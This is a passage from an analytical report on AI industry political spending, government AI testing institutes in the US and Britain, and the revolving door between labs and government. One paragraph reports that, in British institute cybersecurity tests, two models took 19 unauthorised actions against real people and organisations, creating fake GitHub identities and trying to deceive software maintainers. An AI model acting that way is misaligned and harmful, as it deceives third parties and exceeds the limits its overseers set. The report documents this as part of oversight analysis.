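Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its leaders include Carson, the critic of the Great American AI Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026, and Amodei gave $1 million of his own. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections. The restriction may make little difference, because if Anthropic's money covers staff and issue campaigns, the group can spend more of its other donors'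 money on elections.

This split makes it harder to say what "the industry" got for its money. Anthropic's allies may spend more helping a candidate than Leading the Future spends attacking that candidate for supporting regulation.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for a safe Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future made him its main target, and Public First defended him.

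Each side soon claimed that its advertisements were working. In March, when the super PACs had spent $2.55 million between them, each showed Transformer a poll (*Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*). Bores led in Public First's poll but not in Leading the Future's.

AI groups had spent about $27 million on the race by the vote on 23 June. Rogelberg reports that groups favouring regulation spent $19 million to support Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose him. Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million, but counts only the two main networks. Micah Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores came second.

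If the attacks on Bores helped Lasher, about $18 million was spent in Lasher's favour, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, and $19 million in Bores's. The two sides were therefore nearly equal in spending, and Lasher had been the favourite. These totals don't show that Leading the Future beat Bores or that Public First wasted its money.

Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer whom OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Calvin had campaigned for the kind of law Bores wrote, so he has an interest in this explanation. But Leading the Future's co-founder, Josh Vlasto, did not celebrate Bores's defeat when Axios asked about the result. He said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a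 national framework.

The seat still went to a supporter of regulation after the attack. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told both companies that he would not take his cues from them.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks the spending was aimed at other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future was showing what happens to legislators who push for regulation without consulting the industry, and Public First was showing that it would defend such legislators. Stigler described the same kind of threat. It can work without changing the result of any election, as long as other legislators believe it.

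### The networks' record in the midterms

Judged by win rate, both networks did well in the primaries. By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won, two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores won.

Counts like these are weak evidence of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, spreads small sums across races its candidates are certain to win. Fairshake reported a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

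AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That total excludes races for state offices, where Meta has its own super PACs. After the primaries, the super PAC networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and observers told him the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

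Leading the Future spent the most in a competitive general election in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans that either AI network backed in the closest races also lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Most of that money came from crypto groups, so the totals are only a rough guide to the AI groups' results.

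The 2026 midterms went badly for Republicans in general, so a super PAC that backed Republicans in close races would have lost many of them whatever it said about AI. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) nevertheless thinks that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October, before the election, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

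Public hostility to AI may not translate into much political pressure. An NBC poll in March found that 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but in research by David Shor's firm Blue Rose, which Rogelberg also cites, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best on subjects voters pay little attention to. By that argument, AI companies should do better on the definition of a reportable safety incident, which gets almost no attention, than in a dispute over a data centre, which gets plenty.

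### What money usually buys

Research on American politics gives some reason to expect these results. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combines 49 field experiments and estimates that advertising and canvassing change almost nobody's choice of candidate in a general election. It finds larger effects in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. If these findings are right, the AI networks were sensible to spend most of their money in primaries.

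Donations have a weak relationship with how legislators vote. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies and found that in three out of four cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed lobbying on 98 issues in Washington and also found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. On most issues policy did not change, because defending existing law is much easier than changing it. The failure of the moratorium and the later bills, and the survival of state laws, fit this pattern.

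Donating does seem to help people get meetings with members of Congress and their senior staff. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its supporters. When the group said that the supporters were donors, members and senior staff were available three to four times as often. In AI policy, one of Reuters' sources for the Senate draft was a lobbyist taking part in the talks. Few voters have that kind of access, though the resulting draft would let the government block the products of the companies the lobbyists represent.

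Lobbying can also be profitable when its average effect on policy is small. Karam Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated that lobbying only very slightly changed a policy's chance of passing, but that the average return on the money was over 130 per cent. If preemption would save a developer $500 million, and $5 million of lobbying raised its chance of passing by two percentage points, the expected gain would be $10 million, twice the cost. Yet no outsider watching four or five proposals could detect a two-point difference. The defeats of 2025 and 2026 therefore show that the companies cannot dictate federal law, but are weak evidence that lobbying has no effect.

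### Applying the three-part test

The moratorium's design came closest to the standard definition of corrosive capture. It would have removed protections that states had enacted in the public's name, and most of the large companies wanted it. But the Senate rejected it, so the attempt at capture failed.

Another reason the two 2026 drafts fail the test is that neither is law, and it is doubtful that either departs from the public interest as state legislatures had stated it. The House draft keeps most of California's frontier rules and adds audits and heavier fines. The Senate draft goes further. A final bill might keep the preemption but drop the duties, which would change this conclusion.

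The executive order is the serious candidate for regulatory capture, because Trump signed it after Congress had twice rejected the policy, and it offered no protections to replace those it attacked. It falls between Carpenter and Moss's two cases, deregulation by an agency alone and deregulation with voters' approval, since voters had elected Trump but their representatives had rejected this policy.

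The industry also sought what the order tried to do, but it is harder to establish that the industry's influence caused the order. Federal filings show that Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, in September 2025, three months before the order. But Trump had called for a single federal standard in July, before that donation and before Leading the Future existed, so neither can have given him the idea. Earlier lobbying could have, as could his own advisers, including David Sacks. Hostility to regulation and fear of losing to China would also explain the order without any lobbying. Corrosive capture is plausible here but unproven, and the order has had limited practical effect while the main state laws remain in force.

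This evidence would not show whether legislators quietly decided against writing an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores. If many did, the $8 million that Leading the Future spent in Manhattan had more effect than the group's electoral record suggests. Lasher, who saw that campaign more closely than anyone except Bores, promised on the night he won to pursue the same regulation.

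## Government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023. The institutes tested frontier models with the developers' permission while Congress was still debating testing laws. Both need developers to keep giving them access to models, which gives them a reason to keep unfavourable findings quiet.

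An institute also depends on its government for money, staff and permission to publish. In 2026 the White House visibly damaged the American institute, while OpenAI, one of the companies the institute tests, was asking the government to strengthen it.

### What the developers agree to

The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and makes a separate agreement with each developer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, because testers learn little about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack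 if it refuses to do so. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can take place on classified systems. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Hadas Gold that only a government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model contains classified information and might leak it.

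Nobody has to act on the results, though. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government must listen to CAISI. An institute can also do little if a developer refuses access. The British institute had this problem early on. Leading developers had promised access at a summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release.

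By mid-2026, refusing CAISI access had become riskier for developers, because CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models. Other developers may give CAISI access to stay on good terms with the department.

An institute doesn't need a developer's permission to test open models, since anyone can download the weights. CAISI published reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as a Republican senator noted in a letter to the White House (Budd, 2026). DeepSeek could not have blocked the tests by withdrawing access, so the reports are weak evidence of CAISI's independence from American developers. The institute did publish tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024, jointly with its British counterpart.

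### The American institute's first two and a half years

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, it reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Later that month, layoffs threatened probationary government employees, including most of the institute's staff, and Fortune (2025) warned that this might end the institute.

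The administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI was expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but it continued to test models.

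In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns started on a Monday and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the White House was responsible. Officials were concerned about Burns's time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models, and some senior figures had not known about the appointment. Mitchell's sources gave a milder account, saying that Commerce picked someone else while Burns was still joining. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him.

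Industry capture is a poor explanation for Burns's removal. If Anthropic wanted a friendly regulator, it would presumably have been glad to see a former employee in charge. Its competitors might have preferred someone else, but none of these accounts suggests that they asked for Burns to be removed.

On 5 May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By 11 May the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. According to Gold's sources, the White House asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. CAISI was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. The agreements seem to have survived, since CAISI continued to test models.

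### Who wanted a shorter review

Under the planned order, developers could voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release. The draft in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony a few hours before. The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows up to 30 days.

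Gold and Holmes, in *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I*, reported in May that some AI companies preferred an even shorter review period, such as 14 days. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* likewise describes technology companies pushing for a cut from 90 days to 14. Neither report names the companies. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary vetting, but they could still have wanted a shorter review.

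David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, seems to have been responsible for the cut. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited him with securing the 30-day window. According to Kahn, Sacks had phoned Trump on the day of the cancelled signing. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

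AI companies had also warned that 90 days would be too burdensome, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. WIRED's sources said Trump approved the new version because he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

Accounts differ on who else intervened in May. Semafor names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who persuaded the White House to call off the signing. Musk denied this, saying that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. Trump may not have needed much persuading. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the cancellation was Trump's own dislike of regulation.

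Politico called the shorter window the industry's "latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance called it only a "minor win" because so little else had changed. Even the clause ruling out compulsory licensing was already in the May draft.

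How much the public lost depends on how long a review takes. Suppose the government needs three weeks to test a model's hacking skills, the developer needs one week to fix the problems, and a second test takes two weeks. This takes 42 days in total, well within 90 days. With 30 days, the government could find the problems but not confirm that the developer had fixed them, and with 14 it could not finish the first test.

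The actual loss may be smaller. Both figures are upper limits in a voluntary system, so a developer could have offered only two weeks under the draft too. The 30 days also end when the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. A longer American review might also have delayed testing elsewhere. An industry source told Axios it was unclear whether companies could share a model with allied governments during the 90 days.

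On the three-part test, this is the clearest sign of industry influence on American testing. Some companies sought a shorter review, and their acceptance of 30 days apparently helped persuade Trump to sign. The case is stronger if Sacks counts as industry, but he was also on a presidential advisory council and had long opposed this kind of regulation. Harm to the public is less certain, since 90 days was only a figure in a draft, and any capture was probably weak.

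### CAISI goes quiet

The order also reduced CAISI's role. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified method of measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of several bodies the others must consult. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but not with the public.

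A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal attributed this to a growing fear that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

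This fear could justify keeping some results secret, since criminals could use a detailed account of how to get round a model's safeguards. It does not justify stopping the reports altogether, because CAISI could describe how serious a problem was without giving the method. Budd wrote to the White House in late June, asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

The halt had at least one exception. In July CAISI and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the assessment in a letter to Lutnick but complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If the White House had silenced CAISI to protect American developers,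 it would have had no obvious reason to withhold findings that embarrassed their Chinese competitors.

Fall resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official who said the appointment was always temporary, but Khanna asked Lutnick about reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head.

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump ordered the executive branch that autumn to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael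 Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI.

In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the government had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, describes critics' fears that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISSI more attention and money. It still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

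### The British institute

The British AI Security Institute has no more legal power over developers than CAISSI, but the public knows much more about its work.

| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10–15 million | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | About 30 | More than 90 |
| Power to compel access or stop a release | None | None |
| Weaknesses credited to it in system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
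| Published findings about American models, summer 2026 | None known | 19 unauthorised actions by two models |

The Associated Press put the British budget at eight times the American one, and Transformer put it at almost six times, mostly because they counted the American money differently. The Associated Press counted only CAISI's yearly allocation of $10 million, while Transformer added half of a two-year loan of $10 million. A small staff makes information capture more likely. If CAISI's 30 people did nothing but test the five American developers with agreements, each developer would have six people checking it. An institute that small may have to accept some of what a developer reports about its own tests.

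A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's tests and risks. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAISI, which had orders not to communicate with the public and may have reported its findings privately. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington.

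A credit in a system card is also weak evidence of an institute's independence, because the developer writes the card and looks careful when it lists a weakness it has already fixed.

The institute's own publications are better evidence. It found that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive people who maintain software there. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours.

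The episode also embarrassed the institute, because it had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It still published the results and named both models, whereas its first published results, in May 2024, had identified models only by colours. No public report suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew access after the July tests.

### Is Britain too close to the laboratories?

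Critics have worried about the British institute's reliance on AI companies almost since it opened. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that voluntary access gave developers too much control over testing, and that effective oversight would need legal powers.

The British government also wants investment and help with public services from the companies that its institute tests. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July it signed an agreement with OpenAI covering possible investment in Britain and closer work with the institute. A minister who hopes a company will build a data centre may not welcome a report that the company's latest model is dangerous.

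The institute's technology chief, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. A critic might say this gives AI companies a sympathetic adviser in Downing Street. Transformer sees the institute's government links as a strength because its findings reach regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's interim director, appointed in 2025, came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

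The July results count against the idea that developers have kept the institute quiet by giving it access. But outsiders cannot see what the institute has left out of its reports, and a developer can tolerate some embarrassing findings if they don't delay its product. The institute would face a harder test if it concluded that a developer should not release a model at all. The developer would have no commercial reason to put that in a system card, and the institute would have to decide whether to risk losing access by publishing it.

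### Did the companies weaken CAISI?

The public evidence mostly suggests that the companies did not want a weaker CAISI. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal reported the halt to publication, and Gold found that much of the industry saw CAISI as the natural body for developers to deal with. This may count against capture, since companies that had captured CAISI might be expected to have wanted it weaker.

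Developers may have self-interested reasons for this support. A competent institute that can't block a release is much easier for a developer to accept than export controls or a licensing law, and its approval might reassure customers. That gives developers a reason to keep CAISI voluntary, but not to remove its director or stop its reports. CAISI's lack of legal powers is part of the broader failure to pass federal legislation, which some developers wanted and others opposed.

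There is much better evidence that the White House was responsible. Its officials reportedly removed Burns, asked for the deletion of the May announcement and stopped the reports. Officials across the administration were also competing with one another. Kahn reports that the intelligence agencies wanted to run the tests and Commerce wanted to keep them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose side thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. CAISI, a small office with no permanent head for much of the year, was badly placed to win these disputes. It appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before the government forced the model off the market, but Transformer concludes that the test had little effect on the decision.

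The administration was divided over how tightly to control AI, according to a Politico report cited by the IAPP. Sacks favoured light rules, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, and Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wanted voluntary early access. For a time the White House limited the spread of Mythos more strictly than that of a comparable OpenAI model. This could look like a favour to OpenAI, but in June the White House also asked OpenAI to release its newest model only to partners the government had approved.

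The halt to published reports meets the first part of the three-part test, because the administration's own AI Action Plan called for CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. It does not meet the second, because there is no public evidence that any developer asked for the halt. Political control therefore explains the halt better than industry capture does.

Sacks and other investors may have made the administration more hostile to safety testing in general, which would be a form of cultural capture. However, Sacks's known objections were to delay and licensing, not to published reports.

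CAISI's new position could still make capture easier. A developer that wanted to suppress a finding would once have had to persuade scientists at NIST. If CAISI's officials answer to the White House, the developer would need to persuade only a few political appointees, and the public might never learn of the finding.

### The August framework

The framework for reviewing models, which the June order called for, raises a different suspicion, that it favours large developers. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House discussed a draft on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it. Her sources said that various smaller companies attended the meeting. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed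 the framework itself.

The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though Nolan's source said it does not clearly define either condition. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by a group of officials from across the administration. Open models appear to be outside the framework.

Smaller and open-source laboratories worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. If a bank is choosing between a closed model that has been through the review and an equally safe, cheaper open model that could not enter it, the bank's lawyers will probably find the closed one easier to defend. The framework could then act as a barrier to entry even though it forbids nothing. Developers of closed models also help choose the trusted partners that get early access, so they could offer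 favoured customers a head start.

But the framework may also help smaller developers, which avoid a delay of up to a month. According to Nolan, some observers think this will help them catch up. During a review, a company's employees may face limits on using the model, which would hurt a large developer that uses its unreleased models in its own research. Meta and Nvidia, which have published open models, were also at the meeting. Whoever benefits, leaving out open models is strange from a safety point of view, because it also excludes the Chinese models that most worry officials in Washington.

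Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". While the text is secret, nobody outside the process can check whether it departs from the public interest. There is no public evidence that large developers asked for the secrecy or for the exclusion of open models.

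The claim of capture may therefore be true, but it remains untested. The list of trusted partners would be especially useful evidence. A list made up mainly of hospitals, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure would fit the order's stated purpose, while the smaller laboratories would have a much stronger complaint if most of the partners were the large developers' best customers.

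## Officials who move between AI companies and government

A few political appointees now have a lot of influence over how the American government tests frontier models, so it matters where they worked before and where they hope to work next. The movement of staff between government offices and the companies those offices oversee, known as the revolving door, can give a company a sympathetic official, but it can also bring in an expert the government could not otherwise have found.

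An official at a safety institute who hopes to join a frontier developer could please the developer by playing down a dangerous test result. She could also test harder than her colleagues to show that she is good at finding dangerous results, which developers employ people to do. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) models this second possibility. The skills an official acquires to attract employers can make her a better regulator, and she may regulate more aggressively to show that she has them.

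An official's toughness will impress a company that wants technical skill, but a company that wants someone to influence former colleagues may prefer an official who made no enemies. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) add that by hiring former officials, a company shows current ones that it rewards leniency, which makes collusion easier.

Officials who come from industry raise a similar problem. An engineer who has built frontier models knows where to look for faults, but may trust old colleagues too readily or still own shares in a former employer.

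### Fraud cases, patents and lobbyists

Researchers have tested these predictions in other sectors. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers later left for private law firms.

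SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28 per cent more in damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood that the SEC had charged the chief executive. This supports Che's prediction, though on some measures enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

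In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come to the SEC from private practice and other SEC lawyers. However, they could not study cases the SEC decided not to bring, and quietly dropping a case may be the easiest favour an official can do.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied more than a million American patent applications. Examiners who later joined a law firm had granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to that firm than to others, or roughly 8 to 12 extra patents for every 100 applications the firm filed.

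The quality of the applications does not seem to explain why these examiners were more generous to their future employers. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical field, and other inventors later cited the resulting patents 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that they were worse. The examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped to find work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not think this requires explicit deals, since an examiner can be lenient without being asked.

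The two results are compatible, because an official could be strict with everyone except the company she hoped to join. The SEC study measured how tough a lawyer was in general, while the patent study compared how an examiner treated one firm with how she treated others.

Former officials can also sell their connections. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate, and larger if the senator was more powerful. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), reported that revenue also fell after unexpected departures. The lobbyists' knowledge of policy didn't change when the senator left, so their clients had evidently been paying for access. These findings don't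 show that the access changed any laws.

Testers at an AI safety institute have career reasons to be both tough and lenient. When a developer credits the institute with finding a weakness, that shows the testers' skills to a possible employer, but they might lose that employer's goodwill if they recommended delaying a profitable model. The SEC study may therefore be a better guide to how hard testers look for problems, and the patent study to what they recommend after finding one.

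### Pay and shares

The patent office loses examiners partly because law firms pay more. Tabakovic and Wollmann put an examiner's pay after two years at roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while an examiner with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 in private practice.

The pay gap in AI is much wider. Most American federal employees cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, and Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, which is more than seven times the federal maximum even without salary. Governments cannot match this, so they have to recruit people who want the job for reasons other than pay, or who expect to leave.

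Shares create a conflict of interest for people who move from AI companies into government. If an official keeps $2 million of shares in her former employer and works on a rule that would reduce the company's value by 5 per cent, the rule would cost her $100,000, about half the maximum federal salary for a year. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies.

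This law does not cover the president. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Trump's family business has become increasingly involved in the AI boom. Unlike his recent predecessors, Trump has not put his assets in a blind trust, and he has continued to trade stocks in office.

### From government to AI companies

Well-known individual cases cannot show how common moves between AI companies and government are, or how officials behave on average. When Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024, the revolving door was not among the six channels of industry influence that the experts mentioned most. But several prominent officials have changed jobs since then.

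Cédric O was the French minister for digital affairs until May 2022 and later became a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to the company, as Birhane and colleagues note. Mistral was founded in 2023, so he could not have favoured it as a minister. His value to the company probably resembled that of the former Senate staff, since he knew the people who would decide France's position on the AI Act. French ministers need clearance from a transparency authority for private work in the three years after they leave office, which in O's case included the final negotiations on the Act.

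France came to side with Mistral on foundation models, but it had its own reasons. To show that Cédric O caused this shift, someone would need evidence that he was in contact with ministers and that their position changed afterwards.

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister until July 2024, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. His government had relied on voluntary testing, and he had said that Britain should not rush to regulate AI. This policy suited the companies he later joined, but also their competitors, and he adopted it two years before taking the jobs.

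The committee that advised former ministers on new jobs worried that people might think Sunak was giving the companies unfair access and influence. It told him not to lobby the British government on their behalf for two years after leaving office, a period that ended in July 2026. Sunak said he would not advise the companies on British policy and would give his earnings to a charity he had founded with his wife. The donation removes most of the financial motive, but the companies still get his knowledge of how the government works.

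Elizabeth Kelly's career is closer to those of the patent examiners. She left the American safety institute in early 2025 and later that year joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models it had tested. There is no visible sign that the institute favoured Anthropic over OpenAI, but outsiders know too little about its tests to compare its treatment of the two in detail.

### From AI companies to government

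Paul Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning language models until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which the model evaluator METR later split off. He became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and the publication Transformer still described him as holding that post in mid-2026. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, but gave up that position when he joined the government.

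Before Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over his links to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. Their concern was therefore more about ideology than loyalty to OpenAI. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said when she announced the institute's new leaders that it needed the country's top talent. Christiano could affect which dangers the institute tested for and how it interpreted the results, but he could not block a model. Nothing published suggests that he went easy on OpenAI or Anthropic, and his public warnings about catastrophe give reason to expect that he would be strict with them.

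Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's July 2026 results were much worse for Anthropic's model than for OpenAI's. The institute named both models and has found other weaknesses in OpenAI's, which makes loyalty to her former employer a less likely explanation for the difference.

Leung could have more effect on policy as the prime minister's AI adviser, because Britain has yet to decide whether to make testing compulsory. The government has delayed its planned AI bill, and the delay would suit developers, but ministers began postponing the bill before Leung took the post in 2025.

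People can also lose government jobs because they used to work at an AI developer. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI for this reason, although it had let its chief AI adviser keep working as a technology investor.

### David Sacks and his waivers

Trump named David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks was an unpaid "special government employee", a status for temporary advisers who may work up to 130 days a year. He continued to work at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had founded, and said he had asked for this arrangement. Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter questioning whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit.

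In March 2025 the White House gave Sacks two waivers of the conflict-of-interest rules, one for crypto and one for AI. The crypto waiver, quoted in The Lever, covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning policies that affect a whole industry rather than a contract or case involving one company. The Lever also reported that Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier.

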